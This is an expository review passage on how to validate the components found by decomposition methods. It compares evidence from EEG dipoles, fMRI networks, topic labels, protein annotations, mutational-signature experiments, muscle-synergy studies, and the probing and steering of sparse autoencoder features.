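Other proposals change the dictionary's structure or the penalty. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in a hierarchy, so that a general feature such as "female names" should still activate on "Lily" when a more specific feature also covers it. *C²R* penalises features that divide one concept between them. If one feature has an activation of 1 on each of two inputs, its activation vector has length √2. If two features each cover one input, their lengths add up to 2, so a penalty on the total favours a single feature. This helps a user who wants a general punctuation feature, but it could make the dictionary less useful to someone who needs separate features for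 commas and question marks.

### One correct number, several levels or a practical choice

The idea that there is one correct number of components has a clear mathematical basis in ICA. *Model order selection*, a technical note from Oxford's FMRIB brain-imaging centre, starts from recordings x = As with q sources. Without noise, the covariance of the recordings, AAᵀ, has rank q, so the rank gives the number of sources. Noise of variance σ² in every channel adds σ² to every eigenvalue, and one then has to judge how many eigenvalues exceed σ².

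Judging how many components to use is difficult in practice. *Robust Data Driven Model Order Estimation for Independent Component Analysis of fMRI* compared five estimators and found that checking which principal components recur in bootstrap samples worked better than the more common statistical criteria. In *Identification of Homogeneous Subgroups from Resting-State fMRI Data*, two other estimators gave averages of 72 and 77 components. The researchers also compared the consistency of ICA across 300 runs at each number of components from 25 to 110, in steps of five, and used 100 components in their analysis.

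Counting eigenvalues can't give the right size for an SAE, because the covariance of 768-dimensional activations has a rank of at most 768 however many features the network has. A researcher who claims to know the correct number of components should report how they estimated it, what noise they assumed and how uncertain the estimate is. They should also show whether the method finds the right number in synthetic data, and whether nearby numbers give the same components.

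If the structure is hierarchical, more than one number of components can be valid. *ICA model order selection of task co-activation networks* found interpretable networks at every number tested and recommends using more than one. *Multi-model order spatially constrained ICA reveals highly replicable group differences*, a schizophrenia study of over 1,600 people, reports findings that an analysis with a single number of components would have missed. Combining components from analyses with different numbers also made schizophrenia easier to detect from the scans, but the classifier may have improved just because it had more components.

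Researchers who take this view should report stability at each level, identify components that appear at only one level, and show how components at different levels are related, including relationships that don't fit a tree. For example, a "blue square" feature belongs under both "blue" and "square".

Many researchers treat the number of components as a practical choice. *Dynamic interactions of the cortical networks during thought suppression* used 30 components as a compromise between too little and too much division. *Multilevel Mapping of Sexual Dimorphism in Intrinsic Functional Brain Networks* calls the number an analytic choice and repeats the analysis with 15, 40 and 100 components to see whether the results change. Leask and colleagues likewise recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task.

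This is the easiest position to defend for SAEs at present, because it doesn't depend on an unknown true number of features or on a clean hierarchy. A report should name the task, list every size tried with its score, and test the chosen size on data not used to choose it, because the best score may be partly due to luck. Success on the task justifies the size only for that task. For example, an SAE that detects commas well may be the right tool for finding commas, even if the network itself uses only a general punctuation feature.

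## Comparison with independent measurements and labels

A component is more credible if it matches information that the method never received. For example, patterns found in fruit-fly embryos resembled a map that biologists had made with a laser. The strength of this evidence depends on where the information comes from and how easily a meaningless component could also match it.

### Current dipoles in EEG

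ICA uses the EEG voltages but not the electrode positions, so shuffling the channels would make no difference to the components. The electric fields of different patches of cortex spread through the head almost instantly and add up at the electrodes, but each patch alone produces a scalp pattern close to that of a single current dipole. If ICA has isolated one patch, the component's weights at the electrodes should therefore form a dipole pattern, although nothing in the algorithm favours one.

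Delorme, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar*, used this to compare 22 methods on 71-channel recordings of 13 people doing a memory task. They measured how far each method reduced the dependence between signals. The mutual information of a set of signals y is

I(y) = Σ h(yᵢ) − h(y)

where h(yᵢ) is the entropy of one signal and h(y) the joint entropy of all of them. It is zero if the signals are independent. Estimating the joint entropy of 71 signals is practically impossible, but the comparison doesn't require it. If y = Wx, then h(y) = h(x) + log |det W|, so the joint entropy cancels out of the reduction:

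I(x) − I(y) = Σ h(xᵢ) − Σ h(yᵢ) + log |det W|

Delorme and colleagues also counted near-dipolar components, those whose scalp pattern differed from the best-fitting dipole by less than 10% of its variance. Some of the results were:

| Method | Reduction in mutual information (kbit/s) | Near-dipolar components |
|---|---|---|
| AMICA | 43.12 | 48.6% |
| Extended Infomax | 43.02 | 43.8% |
| FastICA | 42.71 | 35.5% |
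| SOBI | 42.51 | 24.5% |
| Sphering | 42.34 | 87.0% |
| PCA | 41.86 | 4.4% |
| ERICA | 38.78 | 39.7% |

Among 18 of the methods, those that reduced dependence more also found more dipoles. With a stricter threshold of 5%, the relationship was nearly linear (r² = 0.96). Within single recordings it was weaker, with an average r² of 0.64, but it was positive in 12 of the 13 recordings. The two measures use different information, since mutual information depends on the signals over time and the dipole fit depends on the scalp patterns.

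Sphering can pass the dipole test trivially. It removes correlations but leaves each component centred on one electrode, which looks like the pattern from a dipole directly beneath that electrode. Delorme and colleagues left sphering out of the comparison because its components' time courses matched those from the ICA algorithms poorly.

Delorme and colleagues' other exclusions are harder to justify. ERICA, SONS and eeA reduced mutual information least, yet 27 to 40% of their components were near-dipolar. Delorme and colleagues left these three out because they reduced mutual information less than sphering did, but so did six of the 18 methods they kept, including PCA. In the published averages, with the 10% threshold, r² between mutual information reduction and the percentage of near-dipolar components is 0.93 for the 18 methods, but only about 0.02 once these three are added. As Delorme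 and colleagues suggest, the three algorithms' default settings may not have suited such large recordings. The relationship is still impressive for the other 18 methods, but it doesn't hold for ICA algorithms in general.

The percentages in the table also don't represent typical recordings, because the researchers chose participants partly by how many dipole-like components ICA had found. Dipole patterns can also come from outside the brain, such as from eye movements and scalp muscles, and two connected patches of cortex that are active together may not fit a single dipole.

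### Resting brains and task experiments

fMRI has no equally simple physical test, but researchers can check whether components from one kind of experiment also appear in another. Smith, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *Correspondence of the brain's functional architecture during activation and rest*, ran ICA with 20 components on six-minute resting scans of 36 people. They ran it separately on 7,342 activation maps from BrainMap, a database of published experiments with nearly 30,000 participants. BrainMap stores only the coordinates of the strongest activations, so they rebuilt each map by placing a blurred spot at every coordinate.

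Ten components from one analysis clearly matched ten from the other. The spatial correlations between matched components ranged from 0.25 to 0.79, with a mean of 0.53. Even the weakest was significant (p < 10⁻⁵) after correction for the number of possible pairs and the smoothness of the maps. BrainMap also labels experiments by the kind of task, and ICA did not use these labels. Components in visual areas were strongest in experiments on vision, and the component in auditory areas was strongest in experiments on hearing and speech. With 70 components, both analyses split the network for movement and touch into left and right halves.

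An artefact of resting scans can't easily explain these matches, because the BrainMap data came from other people, scanners and tasks. But both analyses used ICA with the same number of components, so they could share errors from the method. Many of the pairs would fall below the 0.7 threshold common in SAE studies. About a third of the components had no clear match, mostly because the two analyses had divided the same areas differently. Smith and colleagues conclude that the resting brain uses the full set of networks it uses during tasks, which is a stronger claim than partial matching supports.

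### Topics and human categories

For text, the independent information is often a set of categories that people have already given to the documents. Hoyle and colleagues used such categories in their study comparing the stability of LDA and neural topic models. The Wikipedia articles had 45 broad and 279 narrow categories, and the summaries of US bills had 21 broad and 114 narrow ones. They assigned each document to its most probable topic and compared the resulting groups with the categories in three ways.

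Purity is the share of documents that belong to the most common category in their topic. A model could get a perfect score by giving every document its own topic, so Hoyle and colleagues also calculated inverse purity, with topics and categories exchanged, and combined the two into a harmonic mean, P₁. The Rand index is the share of document pairs on which the groupings agree, meaning that both put the two documents together or both keep them apart. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects this for chance, so that 0 is the level expected from random grouping and 1 is perfect agreement. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much one grouping reveals about the other:

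NMI = 2 I(topics, categories) / (H(topics) + H(categories))

Purity is hard to interpret without a chance baseline. Suppose three documents are about art and three about sport. One topic contains two art documents and one sport document, and the other contains one art document and two sport documents. Purity and P₁ are both 4/6, or 0.67, even though the ARI is −0.11, slightly worse than chance, and NMI is 0.08.

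The averages over ten runs, with 50 topics, a vocabulary of 15,000 words and the narrow categories, were:

| Model | ARI, bills | NMI, bills | P₁, bills | ARI, Wikipedia | NMI, Wikipedia | P₁, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA (MALLET) | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| SCHOLAR | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| SCHOLAR+KD | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
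| D-VAE | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| CTM | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

LDA clearly did best on the bills, but its lead on Wikipedia was small. With 200 topics, D-VAE had a slightly higher ARI than LDA on the bills, and CTM did on Wikipedia. D-VAE also did well on Wikipedia, even though its document rankings were the least stable of all the models. A model's document groupings can therefore match the labels fairly well in each run and still differ between runs.

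None of these scores could be perfect, since 50 topics can't reproduce 279 categories. The comparison also uses only the strongest topic in each document. Hoyle and colleagues add that the Wikipedia categories probably didn't come from a formal content analysis, and they don't know how well two people sorting the same articles would agree. Without a measure of that agreement, it's hard to say whether an ARI of 0.32 is poor or close to the best one could expect.

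### Sparse probing on labelled text

Sparse probing applies the same idea to SAE features. It trains a classifier, or probe, on the few features whose average activation differs most between two labelled groups of texts. If the probe can tell the groups apart, the SAE has features related to the label, although SAEs with frozen random directions also do fairly well on this test.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes trained on SAE features are better than probes trained directly on a model's activations. Their 113 datasets had labels such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They trained probes on 16 or 128 SAE features from Gemma-2-9B and compared them with five ordinary methods trained on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They repeated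 the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a user who picks the best available method on validation data, and measured on separate test data whether this user did better when the options included SAE probes. Comparing many SAE probes with one baseline would have given the SAEs more chances to come out ahead by chance. With plenty of balanced data, the user picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes did not improve average performance when training data were scarce or the two groups were of unequal size. SAE probes also did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

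One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.99, where guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase. The label "living room" would have fit every English example but described the feature too broadly.

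The choice of baseline also mattered. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text beat the baselines 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text. Karvonen and colleagues likewise note that methods without SAEs do better on several of their benchmark's tasks.

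These results are good evidence against using SAEs as general-purpose classifiers. They are weaker evidence that the features are wrong, because an ordinary probe can learn whatever direction best separates the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the network's true features might give only a small advantage.

Their datasets also show that a feature may match labels poorly because the labels are wrong, or match them well because of an irrelevant clue. One feature was active on ungrammatical sentences but often did not match the labels of CoLA, a standard dataset for grammar. The majority vote of three language models differed from the CoLA label on 25% of 1,000 sentences. Where they differed, the feature matched the vote better than trained probes did. In another dataset, a feature separated AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it mainly responded to punctuation,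 and the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop.

### Annotated images

Changing only one attribute of an image removes many such clues. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this with CUB, a set of bird photographs with detailed labels for colours, shapes and patterns, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained four SAE designs, with 128 to 4,096 features, on embeddings from the image models CLIP and DINOv2.

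They first matched features to labels by treating each feature as on or off for each image and measuring its agreement with each label by F1. Since one attribute may be split between several features, they also allowed groups of up to three. For example, if four images show a striped belly, and one feature is active only on two of them and another only on the other two, each feature has an F1 of 0.67 but together they score 1. The procedure adds features one at a time, choosing whichever best covers the remaining images, and stops when the F1 no longer improves.

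Then an image-editing model changed one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, or removed one kind of object from a scene. In the bird example, the features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. TAPAScore is the average change in the features that should switch on minus the average change in those that should switch off. For scenes, where objects are only removed, the score uses only the second term. The researchers used a classifier and manual checks to discard failed edits.

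Klotz and colleagues also tested whether these and three existing scores could distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained SAE and from random activations:

| Score | Separated them on CUB | Separated them on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | yes | yes |
| TAPAScore | yes | yes |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | no | yes |
| MonoSemanticity score | no | no |
| CKNNA | no | no |

The MonoSemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other, and the Feature Monosemanticity Score uses a predictor trained to relate features to attributes. CKNNA measures whether images that were close in the original embeddings stay close in the SAE's activations. It was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones, probably because random projections preserve distances fairly well. TAPAScore separated the conditions best, falling almost to zero without training.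 Klotz and colleagues designed both scores that passed, so a test by other researchers would be useful. Still, the failures of the other three are a good reason to test any new score on both trained and untrained SAEs.

Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. For TopK SAEs on birds, the matching score rose up to a dictionary size of 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more chances of an accidental match, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, but the conflict between the two scores remained. Across all the SAEs, the scores rose together on birds but had little or a negative relationship on scenes. Matching existing labels is therefore not enough to choose a dictionary size.

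### Incomplete labels

A feature can represent something real that nobody has labeled. This is easiest to see in protein models, because biologists have compiled large databases of what the parts of proteins do. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) compared SAE features of a small protein model, ESM-2-8M, with 433 concepts from one of these databases, Swiss-Prot. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, while at most 46 neurons did. When they shuffled the model's weights, no features matched these concepts, although hundreds still responded to single types of amino acid.

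The scoring had to allow for features narrower than the labels. One feature was active at only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall was 1.1% counted by amino acid and 100% counted by domain. Counting by domain is lenient, but that can't explain the results, because the shuffled model scored zero under the same rule.

Even so, fewer than 20% of the features had a Swiss-Prot label. Many of the others were still meaningful. For example, one responded to a repeating structure called a hexapeptide beta helix, which Swiss-Prot does not annotate. Some apparent errors were gaps in Swiss-Prot. A feature for a short pattern called the Nudix box was active on a protein without that label, but the protein does contain the pattern, according to another database.

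The match between features and labels also depends on the model. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that SAEs on a much larger version of ESM-2 captured 49% of 476 concepts, compared with 15 to 20% for the small one. *RumiFold* (2026) reports labels for 13.7% of features in a protein-folding model, compared with 1.1% in an untrained dictionary and 21.3% in an SAE trained on the folding model's input. The share may be lower in the folding model than in its input because the model represents more things that Swiss-Prot lacks, or because its SAE is worse, but we can't tell which from these percentages.

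*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much missing labels can distort a score. Probes on the structure-prediction model Boltz-1 detected helices with an F1 of only 0.41 against Swiss-Prot, whose labels are incomplete. The F1 was 0.85 against labels from DSSP, a program that calculates from a protein's three-dimensional structure whether each amino acid belongs to a helix, a strand or neither. Of the helix predictions that counted as false positives against Swiss-Prot, 90% were helices according to DSSP.

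Even with better labels, single features scored lower than supervised probes. For strands, the best feature scored 0.51 and the probe 0.82. A probe on all the features recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's performance, so the SAE had kept the information but spread it over several features.

### Candidates for a counterpart to the dipole

A dipole test does not need a list of concepts and applies even to components nobody expected, because physics predicts the scalp pattern of any compact source. No comparable law predicts what a neural network's features must look like. Researchers can compare directions with each other, but *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* points out that a plausible sparse decomposition need not be the one the model uses.

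DSSP labels are the closest to independent measurements in one respect, because they are computed from a molecule's geometry rather than chosen by a curator. But they cover only a few known categories, so they can't test whether a feature represents anything else. Most of the structures in this study were also predicted by AlphaFold, another AI model, rather than measured in a laboratory. For models trained on board games, the labels are complete and exact because the position on the board is known. But a network could still play by tracking something other than the squares and pieces on the experimenter's list.

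Another candidate comes from the theory of prediction. Suppose a hidden process with three states produces text. The best predictor tracks the probability that the process is in each state. These three probabilities sum to one, so they can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Earlier studies found such triangles in the activations of small networks trained on data from known processes. The theory thus predicts a shape from the process that generates the data, much as physics predicts a dipole from a patch of cortex.

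In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for these shapes by grouping SAE features with related directions. On a small network trained on five known processes, the method recovered all five, explaining 61% of the variation on average. In Gemma-2-9B it found 13 candidate groups. Unrelated features can also form a triangle by chance, so Levinson tested whether position in the triangle predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version of this test. None of three randomly assembled groups passed according to the listed p-values, although a table caption says one did.

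Three random groups are too few for a firm comparison. If passing had nothing to do with how a group was made, all five successes would still fall among the 13 candidates 29% of the time. The random groups were also mostly larger, with 17 to 51 features compared with 4 to 26, so they had more single features that could beat the triangle. For ordinary text, unlike the small network's training data, nobody knows the hidden states. Levinson had to infer from examples that one triangle's corners stood for first, second and third person, so confirming that interpretation would again require labels.

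## Interventions that test a component's cause or effect

A component can match a label because both depend on some third thing. Researchers can test the component more directly by applying a suspected cause and checking whether the component appears, or by changing the component and observing the effects. Cancer researchers have applied suspected causes to test NMF components, and AI researchers often change dictionary features to test their effects.

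### Exposing cells to suspected causes

To find mutational signatures, researchers use NMF to split the table of mutation counts into DZ. Each column of D is a signature, which gives the relative frequencies of the 96 types of single-letter change, and Z gives the number of mutations each signature accounts for in each tumour. Requiring non-negative numbers makes sense because a process that damages DNA adds mutations and doesn't remove them. According to *Dissection of Cancer Mutational Signatures with Individual Components of Cigarette Smoking*, Alexandrov and colleagues found more than 20 signatures this way in 2013, and the standard catalogue later grew to 60 signatures of single-letter changes.

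Researchers linked some mutational signatures to causes by comparing patients, for example smokers with non-smokers. Zou, Owusu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Validating the concept of mutational signatures with isogenic cell models* that these links are only associations, because nobody controls what people are exposed to during their lives.

Kucab, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *A Compendium of Mutational Signatures of Environmental Agents*, exposed human stem cells to 79 known or suspected carcinogens, including tobacco chemicals, cancer drugs and simulated sunlight, mostly at doses toxic to about half the cells. They then grew colonies from single cells and sequenced the DNA of 324 colonies. Control cells gained about 245 single-letter mutations each, just from growing in a dish. The researchers counted a treatment as having a signature if it caused significantly more mutations than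 this and a clearly different pattern. They subtracted the background pattern to get the treatment's signature. This procedure doesn't use NMF, so a match with a tumour signature can't be due to a shared factorisation error.

Of the 79 agents, 41 produced a signature of single-base changes in DNA. The signature from simulated sunlight had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the signature of ultraviolet light in tumours. For aristolochic acid I, a plant toxin linked to cancers of the urinary tract, the similarity to its tumour signature was 0.99.

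Other expected matches failed, including the one between Signature 11 and the drug temozolomide. Researchers had linked the two because the signature appeared in brain tumours treated with the drug, but temozolomide left a different pattern in the stem cells. This doesn't prove the link wrong, since stem cells may repair the damage differently from tumours. Similarly, an agent that leaves no signature in a dish may still cause mutations in the body, because many chemicals become harmful only after the body converts them. Kucab and colleagues therefore tested 28 agents with added liver enzymes, and three of these gave a signature only with the enzymes.

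### Disabling repair genes

Cells constantly repair damage to their DNA, and a faulty repair gene can leave a signature without any outside mutagen. In *Dissecting mutational mechanisms underpinning signatures caused by replication errors and endogenous DNA damage* (2020), Zou, Koh and colleagues disabled 42 genes involved in DNA repair or copying, one at a time, plus an unrelated gene as a control. They grew the cells for 15 days and sequenced 173 colonies.

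A pattern based on few mutations can differ from the control by chance. Zou and colleagues therefore drew random samples of 50 to 10,000 mutations from the control pattern and measured how similar these samples were to it. They counted a disabled gene as having a signature only if its pattern was less similar to the control than samples of the same size were, and nine of the 42 genes met this criterion.

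The clearest results came from mismatch repair, which corrects DNA copying errors. Disabling MSH2, MSH6 or MLH1 gave nearly identical signatures (similarity 0.99), while disabling PMS2 gave a different one. Tumours with mutations in these genes showed the same division, and so did cells from four patients born with defects in MSH6 or PMS2. One earlier analysis of tumours had linked seven signatures to faulty mismatch repair, and another only two. The experiment fits the second analysis better, so some of the seven may be a single signature that was split into several. However, the experiment used only one type of cell, and signatures can vary between tissues.

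The two studies also show how little a high similarity can prove by itself:

| Experiment | Similar tumour signature | Cosine similarity | Likely cause of the tumour signature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristolochic acid I | Signature 22 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Simulated sunlight | Ultraviolet light | 0.94 | Yes |
| Several tobacco chemicals | Smoking, in lung tumours | 0.84–0.95 | Yes |
| Dibenzo[a,l]pyrene and a product of it | Aristolochic acid, in liver and kidney tumours | 0.86–0.96 | No |
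| EXO1 or RNF168 disabled | Signature 5 | 0.89–0.90 | Possibly |
| UNG disabled | Signature 30 | 0.88 | No |

Dibenzo[a,l]pyrene damages the same DNA base as aristolochic acid, so it leaves similar mutations. Zou and colleagues rule out UNG as the source of Signature 30 because earlier work linked that signature to another gene, NTHL1. No similarity threshold would separate the likely causes in the table from the unlikely ones.

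Unrelated signatures are also much more similar by chance than unrelated SAE features, because a signature's frequencies can't be negative. If all 96 frequencies were independent draws from an exponential distribution, two unrelated signatures would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with the 0.02 typical of random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activation space.

A mutational signature can have more than one cause, because an agent determines what DNA damage occurs and repair affects which damage becomes a mutation. *Mutational signatures are jointly shaped by DNA damage and repair* describes experiments on worms that combined 11 DNA-damaging agents with 53 repair defects. The combination changed the mutation rate or the signature in 41% of experiments.

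Researchers accept signatures without waiting for such experiments. *Study Reveals Hidden Mutational Process in Colorectal Cancer* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026) reports how Kazachkova and colleagues re-examined a pattern from 802 bowel tumours that an earlier analysis had explained as a mixture of known signatures. They found it again in patients from three countries. Its mutations tended to arise later, and in different places along the DNA, than those of the signature it most resembled. These findings are good evidence for a distinct process, but only an experiment could identify it. The catalogue now lists the pattern provisionally as SBS111, although its cause is unknown.

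### Muscle synergies without a nervous system

NMF often reconstructs muscle recordings well from a few synergies, but it could do so even if the nervous system controlled every muscle separately instead of in fixed groups.

Kutch and Valero-Cuevas (2012), in *Challenges and New Approaches to Proving the Existence of Muscle Synergies*, demonstrated this with the index fingers of cadavers. They attached motors to all seven tendons of a finger, moved the finger around and recorded how the length of each tendon changed. They then calculated what each muscle would have done if it had only resisted stretching, independently of the others. Two principal components explained over 80% of this simulated activity.

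The reason is mechanical. For small movements, the changes in tendon length are

Δl = R Δθ

where Δθ holds the changes in joint angles and R describes how far each tendon moves when each joint turns. A finger has fewer joints than muscles, so the tendons can't change length independently. Muscles that respond to these changes will look coordinated even if no signal from the brain groups them.

In a computer model of a leg with 44 muscles, five components explained over 80% of the simulated activity. The same five also explained activity in many other postures. Some researchers had taken such generalization across postures as a sign that synergies come from the nervous system.

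Kutch and Valero-Cuevas also considered people deliberately pushing in different directions. They calculated every way a finger's muscles could produce a given force in each of 16 directions, and two components again explained over 80% of the variation. Studies of human reaching had reported a similar ratio of synergies to muscles, with five synergies for 19 muscles. But a leg model with 14 muscles needed seven components, so mechanics alone can't easily explain very small numbers of synergies in that task. These results show that a good fit with few components is weak evidence for synergies, but not that synergies are absent.

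SAEs face the same concern, as the tests on networks with random weights showed.

### Virtual surgery

Fitting more recordings could not settle the objection, so d'Avella and Pai looked for a prediction specific to the hypothesis that people control muscles in groups. In *Modularity for Sensorimotor Control* (2010), they argued that a person who does so should adapt faster to a change that the existing groups can handle than to one that requires new groups. A person who controls each muscle separately should show no such difference.

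*A modular architecture for trial-by-trial learning of redundant muscle activity patterns* (Dal'Bello, Berger and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which Berger and colleagues ran in 2013. Eight people tensed their arm muscles without moving, and a computer turned the measured muscle activity into a force on a cursor. The force is f = Hm, where m holds the activity of each muscle and H gives the direction and strength of each muscle's pull. The computer could change H, as if a surgeon had reattached the tendons elsewhere.

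Suppose one synergy activates muscles 1 and 2 equally and another activates muscles 3 and 4 equally. After the virtual surgery, the four muscles pull the cursor as follows:

| Muscle | Horizontal pull | Vertical pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 |

The first synergy now pulls only to the right, because the vertical pulls of muscles 1 and 2 cancel out. The second pulls only to the left. A person who can use only these synergies can't move the cursor up, although activating muscles 1 and 3 together would move it up. Such a surgery is incompatible with the synergies. After a compatible surgery, the synergies pull in new directions but together can still produce every force.

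Participants learned more slowly after incompatible surgeries, as d'Avella and Pai had predicted. Their original synergies also reconstructed their muscle activity less accurately, which suggests that they were learning new patterns. Synergies are therefore not completely fixed. *Synergies and Modularity in Human Sensorimotor Control* (2013), from the UBC Sensorimotor Systems Lab, the laboratory of one of the researchers, calls the result direct evidence for synergies.

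This is much stronger evidence than a good fit, because each muscle could still contribute to the task after both kinds of surgery. The evidence depends on the two kinds being equally difficult in other respects, and eight people is a small sample. Dal'Bello and colleagues later built a computer model that learns new uses for its synergies and can also slowly change the synergies themselves. It reproduced the slower learning, but its synergies changed less than the participants' did. Because the model had synergies built in, its success shows that synergies can explain the result but doesn't rule out other explanations.

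One could run a similar test on a neural network by changing how later layers read the activations, then measuring how much training the network needs to recover. The original design would need some adjustment because an overcomplete dictionary usually spans the whole activation space, so almost any change is compatible if the network can combine the dictionary's features freely. An incompatible change would have to be one that no small set of existing features could compensate for.

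### Ablation and steering

The usual interventions on SAE features are simpler. Ablation removes a feature from the activations x, and steering adds its direction:

Ablation: x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

Steering: x′ = x + αdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and α is a strength the researcher chooses. The network then continues its computation from x′. Subtracting the feature from x, instead of from the SAE's reconstruction of x, keeps the reconstruction error from affecting the result.

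Ablation tests whether the network needs the feature on a given input. It can also test groups of features, as when Gerasimov and colleagues switched off groups of stable and unstable features. Steering tests whether adding the feature's direction is enough to produce an effect. It doesn't use the SAE's encoder, so successful steering doesn't show that the SAE activates the feature on the right inputs.

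Such experiments are far easier on a network than on cells or people. Kucab and colleagues had to grow and sequence hundreds of colonies to test 79 agents. Berger and colleagues' participants could not start afresh after a surgery, because newly learned muscle patterns persisted into a later task, as Dal'Bello and colleagues note. A researcher can reset a network to exactly the same state before each test and run it on the same input with and without a single change. Ablating each of 16,384 features on 100 inputs takes about 1.6 million runs, which is less than half an hour at 1,000 runs per second.

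### Steering compared with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with other ways to make a language model write about a chosen concept. The model might, for example, have to work the concept into its response to an ordinary instruction. Even simple baselines outperformed SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this comparison underrated SAEs. When they used labelled examples to choose and label the features, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, which retrains a model by adding small matrices to its weights. Poor steering can therefore result from a bad choice of feature or a wrong label, even if the dictionary contains a good direction. But a user with labelled examples could train a steering direction without an SAE, so the result is weaker evidence that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts.

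When Jørgensen and Hansen chose features only by interpretability, the features still often caused the text to reflect their labels. This finding is more relevant to validation because it can't be explained by the luck that can contribute when a procedure picks the features with the best steering results. They also found that very sparse activations may not be necessary for good steering, contrary to an earlier study by Wang and colleagues.

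A feature can be meaningful despite a low steering score, and a high score doesn't show that the network normally uses the feature. Most of Jedryszek and Crook's steering trials failed, for example, but some might have succeeded with a different steering strength or a better label. *AxBench* is most informative about whether SAEs are a good tool for steering. Finding out whether features are units of the network's computation requires testing predictions about the computation itself.

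### Perturbing features in attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) make such predictions with attribution graphs, which show how features contribute to each other and to a model's output on one prompt. The features come from transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict the output of part of a network instead of reconstructing its activations. The transcoders form a replacement model, and the researchers remove the less important features and connections from its graph to make the graph readable.

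Ameisen and colleagues introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models*, where they acknowledge that the replacement model may work differently from the original. They therefore change features in the original model and compare the effects with those the graph predicts. Suppose feature B has an activation of 4, and the graph attributes 3 of it to feature A. Removing A should lower B to about 1. If B stays at 4, the connection is wrong for the original model, even if removing A changes the final answer.

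Checking predicted effects on intermediate steps is a stricter test than checking only the output. However, it tests the connections better than it tests the choice of features. If part of the network is linear, researchers can use the weights to calculate the effect of any direction on later features, even if that direction is an arbitrary mixture of two real features. A correct prediction then confirms the calculation but gives no reason to prefer that direction to another.

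Ameisen and colleagues studied an 18-layer language model and applied the method to the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces these graphs for models with public weights, so outside researchers can check the predictions. Anthropic says the graphs only partially reveal the steps behind an output, so a successful perturbation doesn't rule out paths that the graph omits.

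### Comparing a feature with other directions

A feature can have the expected effect without being a unit that the network uses. Suppose a network represents two variables along perpendicular directions u and v, and an SAE learns the mixture d = (u + v)/√2. Adding αd to the activations raises both variables by 0.71α. A researcher who labelled the feature after the first variable would see the expected change and might not notice that the second variable also changed.

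Even a random direction usually has some effect. Adding a small multiple α of a unit direction d changes an output by about αg·d, where g is the output's gradient. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a random direction typically has about 2% of the effect of the best possible direction (1/√2304 ≈ 0.02). That is a small effect if the researcher named the output in advance, but the model assigns a probability to each of roughly 256,000 tokens. If a random direction changed their scores independently, the largest increase would be about 4.5 standard deviations above the average. A researcher who names a feature after the tokens it affects most will therefore find an impressive effect for almost any direction.

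In a better test, the researcher uses the inputs that activate the feature to predict what steering with it should change and what should stay the same. They write the prediction down, then steer on new inputs. They repeat the test with random vectors of the same size, drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. If these produce the predicted changes equally well, the effect may only be a general disturbance. Steering strength also matters, because steering very strongly in almost any direction can ruin the text.

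The mixture d could still pass this test, because it affects the first variable much more than a random direction does. The researcher should therefore also compare the feature with other directions in the space spanned by it and related features, which in the example is the plane of u and v. Let selectivity be the squared effect on the intended variable divided by the total squared effect on both variables. It is 1 for u, 0.5 for d, and cos²φ for a direction at an angle φ to u. If the SAE had learned u, no direction in the plane would be more selective, but if it had learned d, half of them would be.

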